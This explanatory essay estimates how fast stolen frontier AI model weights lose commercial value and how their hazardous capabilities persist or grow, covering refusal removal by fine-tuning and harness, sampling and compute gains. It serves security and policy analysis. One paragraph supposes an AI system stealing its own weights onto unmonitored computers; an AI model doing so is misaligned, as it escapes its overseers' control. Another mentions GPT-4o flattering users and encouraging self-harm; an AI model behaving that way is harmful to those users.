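# How long stolen AI model weights keep their commercial value, and how long they stay dangerous

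## What it means for stolen weights to lose value but stay dangerous

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. Nearly everything the model can do depends on them, and anyone who has them can run the model. A checkpoint is a fixed, saved set of weights, stored as a batch of files that takes up terabytes for the largest models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download.

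*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is about protecting secret weights. It concentrates on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models existing when they are developed. It focuses on weights rather than training data or source code, partly because weights are the product of all the expensive inputs to training. A thief who steals them gets the trained model without paying for its training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

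### What a thief gets

Customers of a closed model never have access to its weights. They send their questions to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back answers. This lets the developer filter requests, keep logs, ban accounts or withdraw the model altogether. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines without these controls, and the developer will not see it happen. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes this as unlimited use of the service without paying the owner.

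By RAND's account, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights combine. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). It considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because an engineer could remember it, and thought a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. Running the largest models is harder than this suggests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving and adapting them takes substantial hardware and expertise, so at the frontier the danger lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

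Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so part of the protection against misuse is in the weights themselves. But someone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further.

The owner also can't get the copy back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers who publish weights can try to stop further downloads but can't revoke the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. The same is true of stolen weights. Corrections don't reach the copies either. If a developer discovers that its model gives real help to poisoners and trains a safer version, that version goes onto the developer's own servers. Tse and colleagues note that an update to an open-weight model works only if the people running the copies choose to install it,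 and a thief would have no reason to.

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training the model to give a distinctive response to a secret passphrase, so that the developer could test suspicious public services for it. This would help to prove a theft if the thief offers the model to the public, but it would not recover anything the developer had lost.

This has already happened on a small scale. In 2024 RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024.

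### Two kinds of ageing

Model weights lose commercial value over time but keep their abilities. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts from the observation that weights do not wear out. A system from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did when it was released, so if it earns less, the whole loss comes from the better models that have appeared since. Economists call the rate of this loss economic depreciation. By the paper's measurements, frontier models depreciate fast enough to lose most of their market share within months.

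Stolen weights lose commercial value when a rival's new release takes customers away from the developer, but the thief's copy keeps its dangerous capabilities. If the model could help someone write malware or plan a biological attack on the day of the theft, it can give the same help a year later.

Stolen weights keep their capability, but a capability does harm only where people can use it against something. So the weights won't necessarily stay dangerous forever, or need guarding forever after people stop paying to use them. Tse and colleagues make a similar separation when they estimate risk. They consider the capability, who might misuse it, the setting in which the model runs, and how well society can withstand the harm. Only the capability is in the file, and the other factors can change while the file stays the same.

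### Absolute and marginal hazard

Suppose a thief copies the key to a garden shed with a chainsaw in it. Ten years later the key has the same shape, but it opens nothing if the owner has changed the lock. If the owner has instead stopped locking the shed, the key still works and the chainsaw is still sharp, but the thief can do nothing that any passer-by couldn't do.

The absolute hazard of a checkpoint is the harm that its misuse could cause, whatever else is available. The changed lock lowers it, as a software patch would for a model that finds flaws in that software. The unlocked shed does not lower it at all. What disappears there is the marginal hazard, the harm that a stolen checkpoint adds beyond what people could already do with freely available tools. Write $H_t$ for the harm to expect at time $t$, given the tools within attackers' reach. Then the marginal hazard is

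$$M_t = H_t(\text{free tools and the stolen checkpoint}) - H_t(\text{free tools alone}).$$

The checkpoint doesn't change over time, but $M_t$ can still shrink if defences or free tools improve. LLaMA shows the effect of better free tools. The leaked model still works as it did in March 2023, but far more capable models are now free to download, so an attacker gains almost nothing from having it.

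The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues defined it as the extent to which such models increase misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. They also found that much of the disagreement about open models arose because studies had analysed different parts of the risk under different assumptions. For theft, the baseline should probably exclude closed models, or at least discount them heavily, because closed models come with filters, logs and a company that can cut off the user, and the thief has escaped these controls.

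A stolen model's marginal hazard can fall to near zero because free tools have become just as dangerous. The world is then more dangerous than it was before the theft, even though there is less reason to spend money on guarding the weights. Guarding a checkpoint can prevent only the harm that the checkpoint would add, so marginal hazard is the right measure for deciding how well to guard it. People planning vaccines or patching hospitals' computers still need to track absolute hazard.

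The comparison also has to be made separately for each capability, because a free model may match a stolen one at programming and still trail it in virology. The relevant measure in each field is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other resources available.

### Who would steal weights, and what age does to the motive

Banerjee's post, which its author describes as hastily written, lists seven things an attacker might want, and is sceptical about several of them. The list is useful here because the motives do not all age at the same rate. (The judgements about ageing below are inferences from the list, which doesn't discuss it.)

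Banerjee thinks selling access to the stolen model, the obvious way to profit from it, is a poor plan. A thief, even a state such as Russia, would lack the hardware and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The exception would be an unreleased model that was better than anything else on the market for its price, but the developer could then release its own best model and undercut the thief. Any sales the thief did make would depend on customers preferring the stolen model, so they would disappear about as fast as the developer's own sales of that model.

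A thief could instead sell the weights themselves to a government. Banerjee imagines offers of $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The price therefore depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen model, a government has little reason to buy the stolen weights.

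Research advantage covers two of the seven motives. The first is learning how the developer builds its models. Banerjee expects little from this, since weights reveal not much beyond the architecture. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, though, a thief could ask the model for the secrets. According to a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Methods also lose their value, some within weeks and others over years.

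The other research motive is early access, in which Banerjee sees decent value. A developer may use a model internally before releasing it. If that model made AI research five times as fast, in Banerjee's hypothetical, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much. Of all the motives, this one probably weakens soonest, because it depends on having a model that others do not. Research done with the stolen checkpoint would still be valuable after the checkpoint no longer was.

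A competitor that only wants to catch up can do so without stealing weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of someone else's. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces a new model with its own weights that imitates the original to some degree, so better security around the original weights would not have prevented it. This alternative presumably makes theft a little less attractive to commercial rivals.

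A thief who wants to misuse a model strips out its refusals and uses it for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. This thief doesn't care whether paying customers still want the model, but would have no reason to steal it if a free model could do the same job. The motive to misuse a checkpoint therefore depends on its marginal hazard and may last much longer than its commercial value.

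Two motives remain. Activists might publish the weights because they believe such models should be open to all. Banerjee thinks this very unlikely, and also doubts that a state would publish stolen weights, since revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. Activists have less reason to publish once comparable models are public, but until then publication would give the model to everyone with a reason to misuse it and the hardware to run it, even if the activists meant no harm. The second possibility is that an AI system with aims of its own could steal its own weights by copying them to computers that nobody monitors. In that case, age matters mainly because it affects whether the weights are still in use, since a stored checkpoint that no computer is running cannot do anything.

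Banerjee adds that an attacker may get only one attempt, because developers would tighten security after a theft. States in a technological race would then use that attempt on the newest model. Fewer attackers want an old checkpoint, and a larger share of those who do probably want it to cause harm.

### How strongly to guard a checkpoint, and until when

RAND grades protection on five security levels, according to the attackers a system can hold off. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 adds the standard operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 plausibly adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce RAND's rough scale of attackers' resources, which runs from roughly one person with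 a few days and $1,000 at SL1 to a thousand specialists with several years and up to $1 billion at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is an effort to write a standard for it.

RAND's security levels measure how strong a defence is. RAND left others to decide which checkpoint deserves which level, and the levels don't specify how long the protection should last. Duration matters because the upper levels are expensive and inconvenient. At SL5, the weights are protected by eight independent layers of security and kept on a completely isolated network except when in production use. Maintaining that for ten years, for a model that no longer earns anything, is a much bigger commitment than maintaining it for six months.

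The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, commits its signatories to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. It exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that is free to download. This exemption is a rough test of marginal hazard, though the wording doesn't specify which capabilities to compare.

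Deciding how strongly to guard a checkpoint, and for how long, requires several estimates. The first is its remaining commercial value, because that is what the developer itself stands to lose and so determines how much it will spend on protection without being prompted. The second is the hazard, which depends on which capabilities remain in the file, whether a thief can add to them, and how much harm they could still do in biology and in cyberattacks, where defences may improve at very different speeds. The third is the date when equal capability becomes free to download, because marginal hazard depends on it. These estimates make it possible to compare the developer's private loss from a theft with the external harm to everyone else, and to see how far the developer's own spending would fall short. That comparison is needed to choose sensibly between storing, deleting and publishing an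 old checkpoint, or to set a date when guarding it can stop.

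## Estimating how much commercial value a checkpoint has left

A checkpoint's commercial value is the profit its owner can still expect to make from it. Frontier models have no second-hand market where an economist could look up the price of an older model, so Zhang and colleagues measured what models earn as they age. They used data from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major AI company and can switch models by changing one name in a program. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, and multiplying tokens by posted prices gives a model's weekly revenue. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed this revenue, largely from archived web pages, for 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is a checkpoint sold under its own name and price.

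### How quickly a model loses its share

Zhang and colleagues' main result covers 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they went on sale. They started counting four weeks after each version's first sales, because new models need a few weeks to pick up customers. Twelve weeks from then, the median frontier version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks, and after a year it had about 4 percent of its starting share left.

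Price rises don't explain this, because list prices rarely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose to 18 percent of revenue after its launch in May 2024 and was below 1 percent a year later, though its price changed only once. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose price never changed, accounted for more than 80 percent of revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

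To find out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues had to separate an old model's loss of appeal from improvement in the alternatives, since both look the same in sales figures. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, have a constant appeal. If those versions lose share as a group, the alternatives must have improved, and the size of the loss shows by how much. The researchers then divided that improvement among the models that had gained customers. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share a frontier version lost in its first year, and the developer's own newer versions took most of the rest, while price changes accounted for almost none of the loss.

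The four-fifths figure is less certain than the overall decline. It is based on only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year, and a slightly different definition of "frontier" lowers it to two thirds. If customers tend to stay with one developer, the share taken by the developer's own successors rises to about a third.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same turnover in this marketplace. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its traffic, and none of them had existed in February. But the pattern of replacement was different around individual launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models were barely affected. This is probably compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found, because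 Demirer and colleagues examined about twenty days on either side of a few popular launches, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed versions for a year. Over that year, rivals comparable to a leading model were released more than once a fortnight.

A checkpoint loses its value when its customers move to another model, but the company that owns it keeps the revenue if they move to its own successor model rather than to a rival's.

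### Log points and the formula behind the decline

Zhang and colleagues put the depreciation of a frontier version at 3.2 log points a year. Log points are a way of writing proportional changes so that they add up over time. After a fall of $x$ log points, a fraction $e^{-x}$ of the original is left. For small changes this is nearly the same as a percentage (0.07 log points is a fall of about 7 percent), but for large ones it isn't, since nothing can fall by 320 percent. At 3.2 log points a year, the share left after $t$ years is

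$$e^{-3.2t}$$

which gives 45 percent after three months, 20 percent after six and 4 percent after twelve. The 3.2 is a central value. Different ways of measuring the decline give anything from 2.4 to 3.6, or between 9 and 3 percent left after a year.

The rate can also be predicted from how customers choose. Suppose each customer weighs up capability and price, plus some personal preference that an outsider would see as random. The standard economic model of such choices, called a logit, gives version $i$ a market share of

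$$s_i = \frac{e^{\theta k_i}}{\sum_m e^{\theta k_m}}$$

if prices are left out. Here $k_i$ is the version's capability, and the sum runs over everything a customer could choose. Capability comes from a large set of benchmark tests and is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the models on sale are spread. The number $\theta$ is the sensitivity of demand to capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate it at 2.74, which means that a model one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical one gets about fifteen times the share.

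Now let time pass. The version's own capability $k_i$ stays where it is, while the capability of the alternatives grows at a rate $g$. The top of the fraction is constant and the bottom keeps growing, so the share shrinks at the rate

$$\theta\,(1-s_i)\,g$$

This is the sensitivity of demand multiplied by how fast rivals improve, with a small correction for the version's own share. Frontier capability grew by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6 percent of the market, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.78 log points a year. In the accounting of who gained customers, which uses neither $\theta$ nor $g$, other products took 2.56 log points in the first year. The prediction is within a tenth of that value, which is good for a model this simple.

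Someone guarding a checkpoint can use the formula to update their estimate when its inputs change. If rivals started improving twice as fast, the predicted rate of loss would double to about 5.6 log points a year, and only a quarter of the share would be left after three months. There is some evidence that sensitivity has fallen, which would slow the loss. The estimate was 3.19 before May 2025 and 2.56 afterwards, possibly because most traffic had moved to a few top models that differ little from one another. If every company selling closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 0.53 log points a year to open-weight alternatives.

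### Market share and dollars

The 96 percent loss of market share is a misleading measure of lost revenue because the market was growing extremely fast. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a model that kept a twelfth of its share would have earned as much at the end of the year as at the beginning. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version's revenue was only 8 percent lower than at the beginning.

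OpenRouter's growth probably makes old models seem to hold their revenue better than they do, though, because its paid revenue grew much faster than that of the companies whose models it sells. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total revenue grew about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four and a half times. In a market growing at those rates, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. The 28 versions also exclude those withdrawn during their first year, which had lost share faster.

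The table below combines the central depreciation rate with three market growth rates. All figures are percentages of the level just after the launch ramp.

| Time since the launch ramp | Market share left | Revenue left, market growing 3-fold a year | Revenue left, market growing 4.5-fold | Revenue left, market growing 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45 | 59 | 65 | 85 |
| 6 months | 20 | 35 | 43 | 72 |
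| 12 months | 4 | 12 | 18 | 51 |
| 16 months | 1 | 6 | 10 | 41 |

(The last column is lower than the measured revenue of the 28 surviving versions because the rate of 3.2 also allows for the versions that disappeared sooner.)

Share is the right measure of economic depreciation, because market growth raises every model's earnings alike, regardless of age. The revenue columns are better for estimating what the owner could lose from a theft, and the middle two are the most realistic for a large developer. If the rate of decline is constant, the same percentages also apply to all future revenue. A checkpoint a year past its launch ramp then has between an eighth and a fifth of its future earnings left, which is low but well above 4 percent.

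### Customers who are slow to leave

The rate of decline also differs widely between uses. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming, 22 weeks in legal work and 29 weeks in role-play. Programming dominates the average rate because it makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline over the first year. In 2026, 12 percent of translation traffic went to versions more than a year old, compared with 0.2 percent of programming traffic.

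This makes sense if translators gain little from a more capable model. Demirer and colleagues found that translation used the least capable models of any category, while programming used the most capable. But the flat line for translation is partly an artefact, because customers keep adopting a new model for translation during most of its first year, and this slow early growth offsets some of the later decline. Measured from its peak, a version's translation share falls at about a third of the rate the formula predicts.

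A more serious limitation is that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. The data exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts and the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect an old model to lose traffic at least as fast in its developer's own products as on OpenRouter, because developers usually move their apps to the new model on the day of release. They expect large enterprises to switch more slowly, since a bank, for example, may have spent months testing a model inside its own systems.

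Companies may switch models more slowly, though the evidence is indirect. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, up to June 2025. More than half of the firms there used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to a single model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that older versions of open-weight models stay in use beside newer ones. One plausible reason is that the old version has already passed a company's tests and the company has tuned its prompts to it. However, neither finding measures how long customers take to leave a model. An owner with large enterprise contracts would do better to use its own renewal dates than OpenRouter's average.

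Models usually lose most of their commercial value well before they are retired, so retirement dates are a poor guide to how much value is left. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish these dates, and Zhang and colleagues collected them for 141 models. Developers announced a retirement after a median of eleven months, when the model had 2.5 percent of its peak share and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. They stopped serving it after sixteen months, when it had about 1 percent of its peak share. The median retired version spent its last eight months on sale with less than a tenth of its peak share. These weights therefore spend much of their working lives on live servers, where an intruder could reach them, while earning relatively little.

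### From revenue to profit

Revenue overstates what an owner stands to lose, since running a model costs money. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated the profit from OpenAI's GPT-5 for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI does not publish accounts for individual models, so they used the company's total sales between August and December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. By their revised estimate of March 2026, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to run its models, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up roughly all of that profit.

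In the four months before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. On these numbers, GPT-5 did not earn back even that part of its costs before a successor replaced it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. If we count three more months, with GPT-5.2 as the main model, gross profit comes to about $4 billion, but research and development spending rises to over $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues admit that there is no clean way to divide research spending between models. Some of the $5 billion will have helped to build GPT-5's successors, and some of the work behind GPT-5 was done earlier.

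The loss from a theft is the future profit that the thief could take away. The $5 billion doesn't measure that loss, because OpenAI had spent the money whether or not anyone stole the weights, and it would still have the model afterwards. An estimate of the lost profit should also leave out the cost of serving free users, because a developer that loses a paying customer saves only the cost of serving that customer. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on running models for paying users in 2025, against revenue of about $13.1 billion. That is a margin of around 65 percent on paying customers, close to the 60 percent that Zhang and colleagues assume in their calculations.

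These figures allow a rough valuation of a hypothetical model that brings in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year just after its launch ramp. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, if the market grows by 1 to 1.5 log points a year and future income is discounted at 10 percent, all of the version's later revenue is worth 0.53 to 0.65 times that annual rate. At a 60 percent margin, the remaining profit is worth between $320 million and $390 million. Based on the table, it would fall to roughly $110 million to $170 million after six months and $40 million to $70 million after a year. These estimates are very uncertain, and a model used mainly by enterprises would be worth more for longer, but they give the right order of magnitude, which is far below what the developer spent on research.

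### What a theft takes from the owner

A developer whose weights have been copied can still sell the model. Its direct loss is the profit on customers who switch to the thief's copy, so this loss can't exceed the profit the model had left to earn. The actual amount depends on whether a thief could attract any customers.

Banerjee doubts that someone running stolen weights could undercut the developer, because the developer's costs are lower. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on this, though they collected it for another purpose. They compared prices for 43 open-weight models that were sold by the original developer and at least two outside companies, which is about the closest legal equivalent to competing with a developer using its own weights. The developer charged more than the cheapest outsider 86 percent of the time, and in the median case its price was 3.7 times as high. So outsiders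 often can undercut the company that trained a model. But the gap varied greatly, and for the Chinese developer DeepSeek it was only about 10 percent of the price, which suggests that an efficient developer is hard to undercut by much. Nobody outside the companies knows what the gap would be for closed models.

Banerjee's conclusion seems right anyway, for a different reason. A low price is not enough to win most customers. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost roughly 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. They suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, and that customers may care about reputation, privacy and support. A thief would be at a disadvantage on those last three. Few companies would send confidential documents to a seller of stolen software,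 and those that did could suddenly lose the service if a court or a hosting company shut it down.

If the thief in the earlier example did take a tenth of the customers six months after the launch ramp, the owner would lose $11 million to $17 million. A government that uses the copy internally, or gives it to firms in a country where the owner doesn't operate, may not reduce the owner's sales. The theft of a model already on sale could therefore do great harm to other people but cost the owner little, which affects how much the owner will choose to spend on security.

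### Weights stolen before release

An unreleased model is worth more to steal because all of its revenue is still to come and nobody else has anything as good. But it loses potential customers whenever rivals improve, even before it goes on sale, since the loss of share in the formula depends on the capability of the alternatives and not on the release date. A model held back for three months would probably win about half the share it would have won if released immediately.

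Developers still have reasons to wait. In Zhang and colleagues' model of release timing, each launch has a fixed cost, which includes evaluation, safety work and setting up servers, so developers do better to save up improvements until they are large enough to justify a launch. Banerjee expects a developer to respond to the theft of an unreleased model with a quick release. That would probably work commercially, but the developer would be launching at a time the thief had chosen, perhaps with less time for safety testing. The developer would face these drawbacks even if the thief never sold anything.

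Sales are the wrong measure for a model that speeds up AI research, because a checkpoint used only inside the company earns no revenue and could still be the most valuable thing the company owns. If a competitor steals it, the developer loses part of its lead. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 releases that improved a developer's position relative to the leading companies, by half a standard deviation of capability on average. According to their demand formula, a model with an advantage of that size would have about four times the market share of an otherwise similar model. Rivals normally need months or years to close such a gap, but a rival that stole the model and had the hardware to run it would close it at once.

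### Know-how loses value more slowly

Zhang and colleagues used the same 47 releases to estimate how fast a developer's know-how ages, meaning what a company carries over from one model to the next, including its data, training methods, infrastructure and the pretrained base models from which it makes finished versions. They measured how quickly the lead shrank after each release. The estimates centre on 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, about a fifth of the rate for a single version. At 0.6, 55 percent is left after one year, and it takes more than five years to fall to the 4 percent that a version reaches in one. These estimates are much less certain than those for versions, and one of them, 0.74, has a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.42. But even 1.42 is less than half the rate of 3.2 for a single version, so the conclusion that know-how lasts longer looks safe.

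Most knowledge of these slower-ageing methods is not in the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, though access to the weights can reveal some of it. They report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that stealing such methods could save an adversary years of work. They also think a company could reasonably protect its weights and methods at different levels, such as SL4 for the weights and the equivalent of SL2 for the methods.

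Banerjee remarks that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too. If so, the commercial damage from a break-in could far exceed the value of the checkpoint, and it would last for years. This is a reason to keep intruders out of the company's systems in general, but not much of a reason to keep guarding an old checkpoint after the model has stopped selling.

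Pretrained base models are an exception, because they are both weights and know-how. A developer may release several versions from one base, each with its own name and launch date, and can still be training new products from that base long after the first version is retired. A thief with the hardware could also train new products from it. A base checkpoint therefore keeps its commercial value for as long as the newest model built on it does.

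## Checking which capabilities stay in the file and whether they can grow

Weights keep their abilities because running a model is arithmetic. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The same weights and the same text produce the same probabilities in any year. Individual answers vary because the computer usually picks each token partly at random, but the share of questions the model gets right over many tries stays the same. A digital copy is identical to the original, so copying the weights doesn't degrade them.

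People who rely on a hosted model have no such guarantee. For example, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after an update in April 2025 made the model flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Criminals who use hosted models face the same uncertainty. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, describes malware that uses a commercial model to write parts of its code. When the AI company notices, it cancels the access key and that part of the malware stops working. Neither measure affects someone who holds the weights.

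### What goes out of date

A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops. A model that finished training in early 2024 has no record of software released in 2025, or of security flaws found in older software after training ended. It also tends to write code for the software versions it saw in training. Other knowledge ages much more slowly. The facts in a chemistry textbook are mostly the same as they were five years ago, and people still fall for scams in mostly the same ways.

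A search tool can restore part of what is missing. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a small model trained to use a search engine, a calendar, a calculator and two other tools. It did better on questions about facts and dates than GPT-3, a model about 26 times its size. The extra training took roughly a thousandth of the computing power of the original training. But a search tool only brings in text. The model still has to recognise the right page and apply the information, and it will probably use a program it has just read about less well than one that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

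A stolen model can also get worse at some tasks when the software around it changes. This software, called the harness, passes the model its task, lets it use tools, and feeds the results back to it. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested models whose weights stayed fixed while their harnesses gained new tools, instructions and helper programs. The models sometimes got worse at tasks they had handled before, with the largest losses ranging from 4 to 35 percent depending on which part of the harness had grown. A thief can avoid these losses by keeping the old harness along with the old weights, so they are more a nuisance than a form of decay.

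### What a test at release leaves out

Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. The score depends on the weights, but also on the tools, the wording of the instructions, any further training and the computing time that the testers allow. All of these can improve after release, so the same file may score higher next year.

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this. They reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as asking it to reason step by step, showing it a few solved examples, or having it write many answers and choosing the best. To compare them, they asked how much more training the developer would have needed for the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power $C$ does as well with the technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, then

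$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. When a technique needed extra training, that training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, that is less than $780,000 and sometimes less than $8,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

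These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own. The gains are also mostly narrow. Learning to use a calculator, for example, makes a model much better at arithmetic but doesn't improve its knowledge of law. Some techniques made the model a hundred times as expensive to run. All the models are now old, so the review is better evidence that such gains exist than of how large they would be today.

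### Old weights in newer software

More recent experiments improved the harness without changing the weights. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a program using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly rewrote its own harness and kept a range of versions to build on. Its score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14 to 31 percent on a second benchmark. One run took about two weeks. The result still fell short of the best closed systems of the time, so part of the gain probably came from catching up with harnesses that professional engineers had already built. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a similar result for another system, which went from 17 to 53 percent in 15 rounds, though on only 50 problems.

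*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares public results for the same models in different harnesses. On a version of SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of the problems with a bare harness and 66.4 percent with an elaborate one, OpenHands. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 64.9 percent with the bare harness, slightly less than the older model solved with OpenHands. The newer model gained less from OpenHands, only 5.5 points.

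In Hu and colleagues' experiments on ten open-weight models, how much a strong model gained from a better harness depended on the task. On bug repair, an elaborate harness added less than one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest DeepSeek model they tested. On rebuilding an entire program from scratch, it added about seven points for that model, while weaker models couldn't use it consistently. DeepSeek-R1, the oldest DeepSeek model they tested, gained little even on bug repair. So a model has to be good enough to use a better harness, and its gains then shift to longer, more open-ended work. A stolen frontier checkpoint would be a strong model, and a serious attacker would want it for that kind of work.

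Instructions work in a similar way, with exceptions. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk and Oertel, 2026) found that structured prompts helped the older GPT-3.5 more than the newer GPT-4o, which sometimes did worse with them. The paper suggests that newer GPT models have already learned to work the way the prompts describe. But a newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from some of the same techniques.

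Even the method for picking answers makes a difference. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took three small open-weight models and changed only how the computer chose among their possible answers. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a complete answer $x$, they chose answers in proportion to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ greater than 1. This favours answers that were already likely. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the program writes a draft, goes back to a random point, rewrites the rest, and tends to keep the more probable version. It repeats this many times. On mathematics problems the method nearly matched reinforcement learning, the further training in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and on a programming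 test it did better. It takes more computing time for each answer, but it needs no training at all, and it works on a file that the developer finished long before anyone thought of the method.

For hacking, the clearest demonstration comes from Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They raised an open-weight model's score on hacking exercises by more than 40 percent over its starting level by changing how it worked and letting it learn from its own results. They used no help from experts or stronger models, and limited themselves to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs some tens of dollars to rent. The exercises came from a contest for high-school students, and the test set had only 36 of them, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies. But Wei and colleagues argue that most safety tests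 by developers leave out several of the changes an attacker could make, and the experiment's low cost supports their case.

### More computing time

An attacker can also let the model work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the testers doubled the number of tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes between four and five doublings, so each would add about five percentage points. Around 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at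 the higher limit cost about $10, which a criminal could easily afford.

AISI later repeated the exercise on more subjects. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of success against computing time, because a single score taken while the curve is still rising gives only a minimum for what the model can do. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, could succeed four times out of five at hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. Given 50 million tokens, it could succeed as often at tasks that would take about four hours. As the cost of computing falls, the thief will be able to afford attempts that were too expensive when the file was stolen.

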